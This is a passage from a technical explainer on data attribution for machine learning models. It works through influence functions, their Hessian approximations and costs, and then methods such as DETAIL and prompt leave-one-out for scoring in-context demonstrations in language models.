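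Koh and Liang saw the same effect in a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for recognising a 7, and every 1 appeared harmful. With the full formula, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. The size of the training gradient also affects the score. The gradient is large when the model fits an example badly, so outliers and ambiguous examples can have a lot of influence, while an example that the model already predicts confidently has a score close to zero.

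### Fitting a constant to three numbers

The influence estimate can be checked by hand for a model that always predicts the same number, its single parameter θ. When the model is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the squared loss (θ − y)², the best fit is their mean, 3. The second derivative of the average loss is H = 2, and the gradient for the example 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. The estimated change in θ from removing 6 is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−6) = −1.0. Refitting the model to 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

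| Example removed | Actual move of the fit | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by (1 − 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.67 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order but are a third too small, because H includes the curvature that 6 contributes. After 6 is removed, only two examples constrain the fit, so the same gradient changes it more.

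The last column corrects for this by dividing by one minus the example's leverage. Leverage is how much the model's prediction for an example rises when that example's own value rises by one. Raising 6 to 7 raises the mean by 1/3, so the leverage is 1/3. The correction is exact here because a squared loss has constant curvature. With other losses it is an approximation, equivalent to one step of Newton's method using the Hessian of the remaining data.

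Rescaled influence functions (2025) apply this correction to every example's score. The correction matters most for models with many parameters. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 10 parameters and 10,000 examples the average leverage is 0.001 and the correction is negligible. With 9,000 parameters the average is 0.9, and an example with that leverage has ten times the effect that the plain formula predicts. The correction does not change the ranking in the table above because every leverage there is the same, but it can when leverages differ. Still, Deng and colleagues report that TRAK omits the factor because it made little difference in experiments.

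A query with a true value of 5 has a loss of 4 at the fit of 3, and a gradient of −4. The training examples with values 1, 2 and 6 have influence scores of −2.67, −1.33 and +4. Removing 6 raises the query's loss by 8.25, more than the estimated 4. The leverage correction increases the estimate to 6, and the remaining 2.25 comes from the curvature of the query's own loss, which step 5 leaves out.

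The three scores add up to zero, as they do at any true minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. Influence scores therefore can't divide up a total gain as Shapley values do, and unless they are all zero, some must be negative. Here nothing is wrong with the examples 1 and 2, but they score below zero because they lie further from the query than the fit does.

### What neural networks break

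The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where the Hessian is invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. DETAIL, a method for scoring demonstrations, applies the same formula to ridge regression, which also meets them. Neural networks generally do not meet them.

The first problem is that the Hessian may have no inverse. Suppose the constant model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts their sum. Then a = 3 with b = 0 fits exactly as well as a = 0 with b = 3. Every entry of the Hessian is 2, and it has no inverse because the loss stays the same when a rises and b falls by the same amount. Large networks have many such flat directions, and often some in which the loss curves downwards.

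The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. In the two-parameter model, the estimated effect of removing 6 becomes −4/(4 + λ). A tiny λ leaves the estimate close to the earlier −1.0, while λ = 1 gives −0.8 and λ = 4 gives −0.5. Damping makes the calculation possible but shrinks the estimate. Deng and colleagues point out that λ is hard to choose without a ground truth to tune it against, and that too small a value can badly reduce accuracy.

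Developers also often stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose they stop the one-parameter model at 2.5 instead of 3. If they then remove 6 and continue training, the parameter falls to 1.5, a change of −1.0. Continued training on all three examples would have raised it to 3, so the change of −1.0 combines the effect of removing 6 with the effect of training longer.

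Koh and Liang tested a network that did not meet these conditions. Their small image classifier had not converged, and its Hessian needed damping. Even so, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training images. This result is less general than it looks because the network had only 2,616 parameters and they retrained it from its existing parameters rather than from scratch.

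### The question that influence functions answer in practice

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap arises because retraining starts from the initial parameters and may reach a different minimum, whereas an influence function describes a move away from the current one. The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to their current values. The non-convergence gap occurs because retraining a model that hasn't converged also continues its training. The other two parts are errors from using a linear approximation to a nonlinear response and from computing H⁻¹g only approximately.

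They then defined an object for which the first three gaps vanish, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises the following sum, starting from the trained model:

(average shift in predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the current parameters)

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on its training data, measured by the Bregman divergence. This is the loss at the new prediction minus a linear approximation of that loss made at the old prediction. For squared loss, it is the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, which reverses what the model learned from that example. The last term is the damping, written here as a penalty on moving the parameters. Together, the terms describe how the model would change if its loss on z had to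 rise while its other predictions and its parameters stayed roughly where they are.

The first term is zero when nothing changes, so the current model minimizes it by construction, even if training stopped early. For the constant model trained to 3, without damping, the proximal Bregman response to removing 6 is a fit of 1.5, the same as leave-one-out. If training stopped at 2.5, the response is a fit of 0.75, a move of −1.75, whereas continued training without 6 moves the fit by −1.0.

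The same definition accounts for the use of the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian in most practical methods. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, it never has downward curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped Gauss–Newton formula gives the exact influence for the proximal Bregman objective, rather than a further approximation. The curvature of the network's outputs in the parameters drops out because the Bregman term has zero slope at the current predictions.

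To see how well each target fits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates with the changes in test loss. These are the ordinary correlations for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
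| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few removals, individual values in the first two columns are unreliable. The perceptron's −0.55 becomes 0.01 as a rank correlation. The contrast with the last column is too large and too consistent to be noise, although the rank correlations in that column are lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five parts. This is discouraging for leave-one-out estimates on large language models, which developers rarely train to convergence.

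Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate, not fragile as earlier critics had claimed, but that they measure something other than the effect of retraining without an example. They argue that this measure still serves many of the old purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is a fair defence for someone who wants a list of training texts to inspect, but it doesn't help in a dispute over copyright or blame, where the question is whether the model would have given the same answer if a text had never been in the training set. Other methods try to estimate that effect more closely by following training step by step. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the proximal Bregman response as its target and the damped Gauss–Newton matrix throughout.

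### Solving without building the Hessian

A model with 100 million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating H⁻¹q with repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. One such procedure, LiSSA, is based on the series 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, which approaches 1/h when h is between 0 and 2. For h = 0.5, the partial sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75, …, approaching 2. LiSSA does the same with matrices and uses a random training example or small batch at each step.

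The result, H⁻¹q, can be reused for every training example, so each score then takes one dot product. But the procedure must be run again for each new query. Stopping the series early also acts like extra damping, which changes the quantity being estimated as well as adding noise. Most methods for language models instead replace the Hessian with something simpler that they can prepare once.

### What the cheaper methods put in the Hessian's place

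TracIn and gradient similarity put nothing there. In practice, TracIn adds up gradient dot products over a few saved versions of the model rather than over every training step. Gradient similarity uses only the final model and often divides each gradient by its length first. Without that division, both methods would rank A over B in the two-parameter example above, but with it A and B tie. Dividing by length keeps a few texts with enormous gradients from topping every list, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it also gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text, so fragments such as a place name and a date rank highly.

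TRAK, by Park and colleagues, shrinks the problem with a random projection. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress hundreds of millions of numbers to a few thousand or tens of thousands. Its gradients are those of the margin, the log-odds of the correct answer, and the score is

TRAK score of z = φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_z × (1 − p)

where φ_q and φ_z are the compressed gradients of the query and the example, Φ stacks those of all training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is small enough to invert directly. The factor 1 − p reduces the score of an example that the model already gets right with confidence. TRAK then averages over several trained models to reduce the noise from any one of them, and its score is positive for helpful examples without a change of sign.

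A random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, but inverting a projected matrix does not give the projection of its inverse. In the two-parameter example, projecting everything onto the direction (1, 1) merges the curvatures of 100 and 1 into a single value of 50.5. A then scores 0.20 and B scores 0.04, where the correct values are 0.1 and 2. Reducing two parameters to one is an extreme case, and TRAK keeps thousands of dimensions. Still, Deng and colleagues consider the usual mathematical justification for the projection incomplete because of this problem with the inverse.

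The random matrix can be too big. Compressing the gradient of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix with about 4.1 billion entries. Like the ghost dot-product, LoGra works with the layer's inputs and error signals instead of the full gradient. At each word position, it uses one small matrix to compress the 1,000 inputs to 64 numbers and another to do the same for the 1,000 error signals. It then multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, which also gives 4,096 numbers. The two matrices have 128,000 entries in total.

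K-FAC uses the same structure to simplify the curvature. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs and the error signals are statistically independent, so the curvature becomes a Kronecker product, the table formed by multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of another. The first matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the second describes how the error signals vary together. Inverting the product only requires inverting these two small matrices.

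The independence assumption is not strictly true. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one in a second pass through the data, which provably gives a closer approximation. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, with 16 query pairs per grammatical phenomenon, the two methods ranked training sentences almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.97). How the curvature was applied mattered more. A version that processed queries in batches, compressing each query's gradient to save memory, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. Two studies that both report "K-FAC influence" may therefore be using noticeably different scores.

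TrackStar, the method behind the Google comparison of influential and supporting passages, estimates the curvature from the autocorrelation of the gradients. It multiplies every pair of entries in each compressed gradient to form a matrix, then averages these matrices over the training texts. It also mixes in a second matrix computed from the queries, which reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those produced by a common sentence template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length one.

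How closely this average resembles the Hessian depends on how well the model fits the data. In the constant model, the three gradients are 4, 2 and −6, so the average of their squares is 18.7, while the Hessian is 2. If the numbers were ten times as far from their mean, the average square would be 1,870 and the Hessian would still be 2. The autocorrelation measures how widely the gradients scatter. For a model that predicts probabilities, this scatter matches the curvature on average if the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, as they are in K-FAC. TrackStar uses the observed labels instead, so Sindlinger and colleagues describe its matrix as only a loose guide to the Hessian.

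Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid inversion by sampling many sets of parameters near the trained ones, with low-loss parameters more likely. The score of a training example z is the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across these samples, so z counts as helpful if the two losses tend to be low together. For the constant model with the query at 5, the exact covariance gives the example 6 a score of 4.06. The influence function gives 4 because its straight-line estimate leaves out curvature. Flat directions cause no division by zero, because the samples spread out along them. However, the method requires computing the loss of every training example at every sample. Kreer and colleagues give its present limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and list the choice of sampling settings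 as an open problem.

Deng and colleagues call it an open question whether the scores still approximate leave-one-out after so many substitutions or measure something else. What a score measures also depends on the loss and on the tokens over which the loss is computed.

### Cost and storage

For a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the description of the curvature takes up the following space:

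| Treatment of the layer's curvature | Numbers to store | Passes over the training data before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 trillion | 1 |
| None (TracIn, gradient similarity) | 0 | 0 |
| Kronecker factors (K-FAC) | 2 million | 1 |
| Kronecker factors with remeasured curvature (EK-FAC) | 3 million | 2 |
| Autocorrelation of gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers | 16.8 million | 1 |
| Kronecker factors of the compressed gradients (LoGra) | 8,192 | 1 |

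With reductions this large, the Hessian is no longer the main bottleneck. Every score still requires the gradient of a training text, and a full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per entry, that is 14 gigabytes per text and 14 petabytes for a million texts. Compressed to 4,096 numbers in each of 200 layers, a million gradients fit in about 1.6 terabytes. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend computing compressed gradients once, storing them on disk and comparing each new query with them.

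*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that also saves work without compression. It can store a layer's gradient either as the full table or as two lists containing the inputs and error signals for every token. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the lists take less space for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. But using the lists to compute the dot product of two texts' gradients requires comparing every token of one text with every token of the other, so the full table is better for long texts. The library estimates which form is more efficient for each layer and operation, and uses that one.

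Liu and colleagues compared their library with three others built for language models, LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson. On the same hardware, they measured an average throughput 3.2 times that of the fastest competitor. Their library also ran several attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 graphics processors. Each of those runs scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in total, so they show that the model fits on this hardware but don't show that its whole training corpus can be searched this way. Sindlinger and colleagues, by contrast, used small GPT-2 models and searched over 5 million sentences. Their project took 1,730 hours of processor time, including failed runs.

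Some researchers reduce computation by scoring only part of the model or part of the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* leaves out the attention layers and uses a word-matching search to choose candidate texts before computing any gradients. A text that shares no distinctive words with the query never gets a score, even if it is influential.

The formula's symmetry also makes it possible to avoid computing gradients for the training texts. Since qᵀH⁻¹g equals gᵀH⁻¹q, a small step on z changes the query's loss by as much as a small step on the query changes z's loss. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of the model briefly towards a generated text and another copy away from it. They then run the training texts through both copies and rank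 them by how much their losses differ. Because the ranking uses the absolute difference, it doesn't distinguish helpful texts from harmful ones.

### Scores without gradients

RepSim ranks training texts by how similar their hidden states are to the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Each text requires one forward pass and a few thousand stored numbers. The argument for RepSim is that texts the model processes similarly, including paraphrases, have similar hidden states, and that the method doesn't require a minimum of the loss, an inverse Hessian or damping.

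RepSim is closely related to gradient similarity. At a single position in the model's last layer, the dot product of two gradients is the similarity of the hidden states multiplied by the similarity of the error signals. RepSim keeps the first factor and drops the second, which carries the information about labels. Two copies of a film review, one labelled favourable and the other hostile, have the same hidden state if the model reads only the review, so RepSim gives them the same score. Their gradients point in opposite directions, and an influence function would usually count one as helpful and the other as harmful.

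Koh and Liang had already objected to this kind of similarity in their work on images. They studied a neural network that distinguished dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it classify one fish were pictures of dogs that it represented very differently from that fish, so a search for similar images would have missed them.

The other common score without gradients is word overlap, as measured by BM25. It has succeeded at tracing facts, its search takes seconds, and anyone can check the result by reading it. Berdoz and colleagues object that attribution seeks causal influence rather than shared vocabulary, but their own results give overlap some support. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts, let it generate sentences, and then, for each method, took one further training step on the text it ranked first. The step on BM25's choice changed the probability of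 the generated sentence by 159% on average, against 134% for their own method, 3.9% for a version of TrackStar and 1.6% for a random text. Training on a near-copy of a sentence will almost inevitably change that sentence's probability, so this test favours overlap. When they repeated it on a model trained on literary texts, where the generated sentences were linked to the training texts by style rather than fact, BM25's first choice changed the probability by 76% and their own method's by 98%.

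## Scoring demonstrations through a regression on the model's hidden states

Influence functions don't apply directly to a prompt, because they estimate a change in trained parameters, and adding or removing a demonstration doesn't change a model's parameters. The model wasn't trained to minimise a loss on the demonstrations, so there is no minimum to start from and no Hessian to invert. The influence formula also treats its examples as an unordered set, but rearranging the demonstrations can change the model's answer. A demonstration spans many tokens, so a method that scores single tokens needs a rule for combining their scores.

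*DETAIL* (2024) avoids these obstacles by assuming that the model fits a small regression to the demonstrations while it processes the prompt. The regression's weights do depend on the demonstrations, so the influence formula applies to the regression. The scores describe the language model only to the extent that its behaviour follows the regression.

### Regression inside the forward pass

Most language models are transformers, which keep a hidden state for every token and update it layer by layer. In a self-attention layer, each token receives a weighted sum of values computed from other tokens. The weights depend on dot products between vectors computed from the tokens' hidden states. A function called softmax normally converts the dot products into positive weights that sum to 1, but linear self-attention omits this function.

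Suppose that each demonstration is a single token containing an input x and a label y. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient descent step of size η on the squared error makes this prediction for the query:

prediction = (η/n) × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

A linear self-attention layer can compute exactly this sum, using the dot products as attention weights and the labels as values. For example, if three demonstrations have input 1 and labels +1, +1 and −1, and the query also has input 1, then with η = 1 the layer outputs (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. In this case, that is also the least-squares fit.

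von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for one layer of linear self-attention. They also covered the case where a small network first turns each input x into a list of features m(x). Stacking such blocks can solve a least-squares problem on the features, which amounts to kernel regression with m(x) · m(x′) as the similarity between two inputs. DETAIL takes its regression from this result. A further proof shows that an extra attention layer can merge inputs and labels that arrive as separate tokens, as they do in text.

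These proofs show that suitable parameters exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) treats whether training finds them as a separate problem. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small models on random linear regression problems, mostly with 10 inputs and 10 examples each. A single linear layer learned the constructed parameters, apart from a rescaling. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer and matched a variant that also corrects for curvature. Adding softmax and the other standard components made the match worse. The researchers limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

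In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer with softmax attention and a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on one example or, with larger hidden states, one update of a ridge regression. Ridge regression is least squares with an added penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. They then trained transformers on linear problems with eight inputs. One-layer models behaved most like a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like ordinary least squares. When the labels were noisy, a large model followed the ridge regression whose penalty was optimal for that amount of noise.

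*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a curvature-based method rather than gradient descent. This disagreement matters little for DETAIL because the influence formula describes a fitted regression regardless of how the model reached the fit. However, a model that took only one or two gradient steps would usually not reach that fit. DETAIL assumes that a language model trained on ordinary text behaves as if it had fitted a regression to the demonstrations, and neither group tested that assumption.

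### How DETAIL computes a score

DETAIL works on classification tasks, in which every demonstration has a label from a short list:

1. Write the demonstrations and the query in the same format, such as "Input: … Output: …", leave out the query's label, and run the model once.
2. In a middle layer, read the hidden state of the last token before each label, here the colon after "Output". Read the query's hidden state at the same place.
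3. Optionally, compress the hidden states with a random projection.
4. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the demonstrations' labels from their hidden states.
5. Compute the gradient of the regression's loss on each demonstration and on the query, with respect to the regression's weights.
6. Combine the gradients with the influence formula.

In symbols, if mᵢ is the hidden state for demonstration i, β the fitted weights and n the number of demonstrations, then

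score of i = n × qᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹gᵢ

where gᵢ = mᵢ × (fitted value − label) + λβ, q is the same expression for the query, and K is the sum of mᵢmᵢᵀ over the demonstrations. A positive score marks a helpful demonstration. The regression has a simple, constant Hessian, so DETAIL avoids most of the approximations that influence functions need for a neural network's own parameters.

Each demonstration spans many tokens, so DETAIL reads only one hidden state per demonstration, at the colon before the label. It uses the colon because earlier work found that information flows from the input words towards the label position. The label token also worked in DETAIL's experiments, but the colon comes before the label, so a demonstration's features don't include its own label.

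A middle layer's hidden states can still contain information about the labels of earlier demonstrations, because attention in the preceding layers can carry it forward. The query's hidden state may already contain much of the model's answer. The proof by von Oswald and colleagues uses features computed from each input separately, before attention mixes the tokens. It therefore doesn't cover DETAIL's regression, which uses features that in-context learning has already shaped.

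This makes the scores sensitive to order, because moving a demonstration changes the text before other demonstrations and therefore changes their hidden states. But the influence formula holds the hidden states fixed when it estimates the effect of a demonstration. For example, deleting the third of 20 demonstrations from the prompt would change the hidden states of the 17 that follow and of the query, and the score does not reflect those changes.

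### Three demonstrations and an odd label

Each of the three demonstrations above has a single feature equal to 1. Their labels are +1, +1 and −1, and the query has feature 1 and label +1. Without a penalty, the fitted weight is the average label, 1/3, so the regression predicts 1/3 for every input. Its error on the query is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. Since n and K both equal 3, they cancel, and each score is the query's error times the demonstration's error.

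| Demonstration | Label | Error (fitted value − label) | Test influence | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Second | +1 | −2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Third | −1 | 4/3 | −8/9 | 16/9 |

Test influence measures how each demonstration affects the regression's fit to a query's label. The first two demonstrations have positive scores because they move the fit closer to the label, while the third moves it further away and has a negative score.

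Self-influence uses the demonstration itself as the query, so here it is the squared error. A high value means the regression fits the demonstration's label poorly given the other demonstrations. DETAIL reuses the hidden states from the original prompt, so one run of the model gives the self-influence of every demonstration. Moving each demonstration to the end as a new query would take a separate run, and its hidden state would change with its position.

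The third demonstration stands out on both measures, but high self-influence shows that a demonstration disagrees with the others, not that its label is wrong. Suppose +1 is the correct label for all three inputs and two of them are wrongly labeled −1. The one correct demonstration then has the highest self-influence, 16/9. Its test influence for a correctly labeled query is also 16/9, which marks it as the only helpful one. Test influence identifies it correctly because someone has supplied the query's correct label.

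The prompt leaves out the query's label, but the algorithm requires it. If the query's label in the original example is −1 instead of +1, the test influences become −8/9, −8/9 and 16/9. If the model's own answer is used as the label, a positive score means that the demonstration supports that answer, whether or not the answer is correct. To choose demonstrations for future queries whose labels are unknown, DETAIL adds up each demonstration's scores over a separate set of labelled examples.

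The formula leaves out some constant factors, so the scores here must be multiplied by 2/3 to give estimated changes in loss. Removing either +1 demonstration is then estimated to raise the query's squared error by 0.30, and removing the −1 demonstration to lower it by 0.59. Refitting the regression gives a rise of 0.56 and a fall of 0.44. The estimates have the right signs, but removing the −1 demonstration has the larger estimated effect and the smaller actual one. So even if a model did perform this exact regression, DETAIL could misjudge the size of an effect when the prompt has only a few demonstrations.

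### The penalty and the projection

With a prompt of 20 demonstrations, the regression has thousands of weights but only 20 labels to fit. Without a penalty, it could normally match every label exactly, including the wrong ones, so all the errors and all the scores would be zero. The penalty λ prevents a perfect fit, and its size determines how much error remains.

*DETAIL* gives no general rule for choosing λ. It uses 1 for test influence in large language models, 0.01 for a small custom transformer, and 10⁻⁹ for finding wrong labels. The stated reason for the last value is that a larger penalty would erase information held in the Hessian. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the hidden states. In the three-demonstration example, λ = 1 lowers the fitted value from 1/3 to 1/4. If the feature were 10 instead of 1, the same λ would lower it by only about 0.3%. Hidden states vary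 in scale between models and layers, so a λ that works for one may not suit another.

The penalty also enters the scores directly, through the term λβ in each gradient. For test influence, this term adds the same amount to every demonstration's score, so the ranking stays the same, but a demonstration with a score near zero can switch from helpful to harmful. For self-influence, the term can also change the ranking. A very small λ doesn't remove this effect when the regression has more weights than labels, because the errors shrink along with λ.

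*TICDA* (2026) applies the same idea to in-context learning on tables of data and derives a simpler expression, in which a demonstration's self-influence is its leverage times its squared error. In the example above, each leverage is 1/3, so the third demonstration gets 1/3 × 16/9 = 16/27. This is DETAIL's value without the factor n, which DETAIL's published algorithm also drops.

Hidden states in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 4,096 entries, which makes K + λI slow to invert, so a random projection compresses them first. Compressing them to 1,000 entries made the computation about ten times faster on a model of this size, and using more than 1,000 didn't improve the detection of wrong labels. For 20 points and 1,000 dimensions, the theory that *DETAIL* cites allows an error of about 16% in the squared distances between points.

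The projection isn't strictly necessary. The algorithm already finds β by inverting a 20 × 20 matrix of dot products between demonstrations instead of the much larger one. The same algebra gives exact influence scores from the full hidden states, because each demonstration's gradient is a combination of the 20 hidden states.

### Do pretrained language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that research supports the claim that some transformer parameters make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. They argue that this research has little bearing on whether the equivalence holds for any well-defined task in models pretrained on natural text, because the models in those experiments trained only on sequences of regression examples. Language models acquire in-context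 learning while training on text that rarely resembles such sequences.

They also compared the constructed parameters with real ones. At the dimensions of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the construction requires the matrices that produce the attention dot products to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones have far fewer. This difference doesn't rule the construction out. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of their matrices need to match it, and many pairs of matrices without any zeros have the same product as the constructed pair.

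The argument from order is stronger. The order of the demonstrations affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on a whole batch. Order can matter when gradient descent updates on one example at a time, as in the construction of Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, so Shen and colleagues also tested SGD and Adam. They put eight demonstrations from a news classification task in ten different orders. LLaMA-7B's in-context predictions varied considerably more across these orders than those of the fine-tuned models.

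This counts against the idea that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the model. It is weaker evidence against a regression on hidden states, because the hidden states change with the order of the demonstrations, so even a regression that ignores order will give different answers.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight demonstrations that they had placed in the prompt, then compared the ten most probable next tokens from fine-tuning and in-context learning. The two methods' predictions agreed less with each other than in-context learning's predictions did before and after the demonstrations were reordered. On the news task, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512. The researchers suggest that the model may use demonstrations to recognise a task and then draw on what it has already learned about that task.

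To test the idea that the model contains a smaller learner, they updated just one matrix in one layer, and the gap remained. But they couldn't search every subset of parameters, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined well-known evidence from real language models. Dai and colleagues had reported that demonstrations change a model's internal activity in much the same direction as fine-tuning on them does. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and added untrained models, which can't learn in context, as a baseline. The untrained models matched or beat the trained ones on similarity of attention outputs in four of five datasets. The trained models did better on a corrected measure of attention weights in three of the five.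 Similarity of attention outputs therefore can't serve as evidence that pretraining teaches a model gradient descent.

They also pointed out that each layer in a forward pass depends only on the layers before it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates a layer using gradients from later layers. A version of gradient descent without feedback from later layers was more similar to in-context learning, but the similarity was still low. The average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

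Deutch and colleagues use these results to challenge the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the whole model. They note that research on small regression models concerns a different kind of gradient descent, which often involves no feedback from later layers. DETAIL relies on that narrower idea, so their findings don't refute it but leave it without support from real models.

Later work hasn't closed the gap. *Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent "a prominent hypothesis". *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which is close to what DETAIL assumes. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) considers prompts that contain earlier outputs and their scores. It proves that self-attention can combine these in a way that resembles a reinforcement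 learning algorithm, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. This result, too, is mainly about what self-attention could do with suitable parameters.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) points to a different problem for methods based on hidden states. In its experiments, models' hidden states encoded the structure of a sequence about equally well under two prompt formats, but the models predicted the next item less well under one of them. It concludes that representations learned in context are "largely inert". If that also holds for classification prompts, DETAIL's regression could find a pattern in the hidden states that has little effect on the model's answer.

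### If the regression is only a convenient model

Even if the language model performs no internal regression, the score is still a correct influence estimate for the regression that DETAIL fits. If we ignore the penalty, the score is positive when shifting the fit slightly towards the demonstration's label would also bring it closer to the query's label. This depends on how the two hidden states overlap, after allowing for the other demonstrations, and on whether the two labels would move the fit in the same direction. The score therefore describes the model's representations, and it is more informative than the hidden-state similarity used by RepSim, which does not directly account for the labels. *TICDA* likewise describes its own regression as a surrogate.

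Good results in practice don't show that the model performs a regression internally. DETAIL's scores separated helpful from harmful demonstrations, though inconsistently, even in Mamba, which isn't a transformer and so falls outside the theory. *DETAIL* suggests the inconsistency may be due to Mamba's smaller size. A regression on hidden states can be useful wherever those states group similar inputs together, however the model uses them.

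This surrogate can miss other ways that demonstrations help. If all three labels in the example were +1, the regression would fit them perfectly and every demonstration would score zero. But the demonstrations might still show the model which answers are allowed, what format to use, or that the task is sentiment rather than topic. DETAIL's experiments reduced the role of prior knowledge by replacing the usual labels with arbitrary letters, so the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt. With ordinary labels such as "positive" and "negative", a capable model may need little from the demonstrations, in which case a regression that has to learn the task from scratch approximates the model less well.

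One quick check is to compare the regression's predicted label for the query with the model's answer. If they differ, the scores can't explain that answer. A match is only weak evidence that they do, because the regression and the model can reach the same label by relying on different demonstrations. Finding out which demonstrations the model relied on requires changing the prompt and running the model again.

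## Scoring demonstrations by changing the prompt

The most direct way to find out how a demonstration affects a model's output is to change the prompt and run the model again. This requires no access to the model's parameters or hidden states, and no theory of how in-context learning works.

### Leave-one-out in a prompt

The smallest change is to delete one demonstration, and the resulting change in utility is that demonstration's leave-one-out score. With n demonstrations, this takes n + 1 runs of the model per query, so scoring 20 demonstrations on 100 queries takes 2,100 runs. The model isn't retrained, so the score doesn't need to be averaged over random initialisations or training orders, and it is exact for that prompt and those queries.

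As with training data, two demonstrations that make the same point can both score zero. Deleting a demonstration also changes the balance of labels. If a prompt contains one hostile film review and three favourable ones, deleting the hostile review leaves only one label, which models tend to repeat for every query. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, classified film reviews at close to chance when all four demonstrations had the same label. The hostile review would therefore get a high score, even though another hostile review might have worked just as well.

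### Averages over random prompts

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, scored a pool of candidate demonstrations by trying each one in many different prompts. They drew random sets of k candidates, measured the accuracy of each resulting prompt on validation queries, and computed:

in-context influence of i = average accuracy of prompts with i − average accuracy of prompts without i

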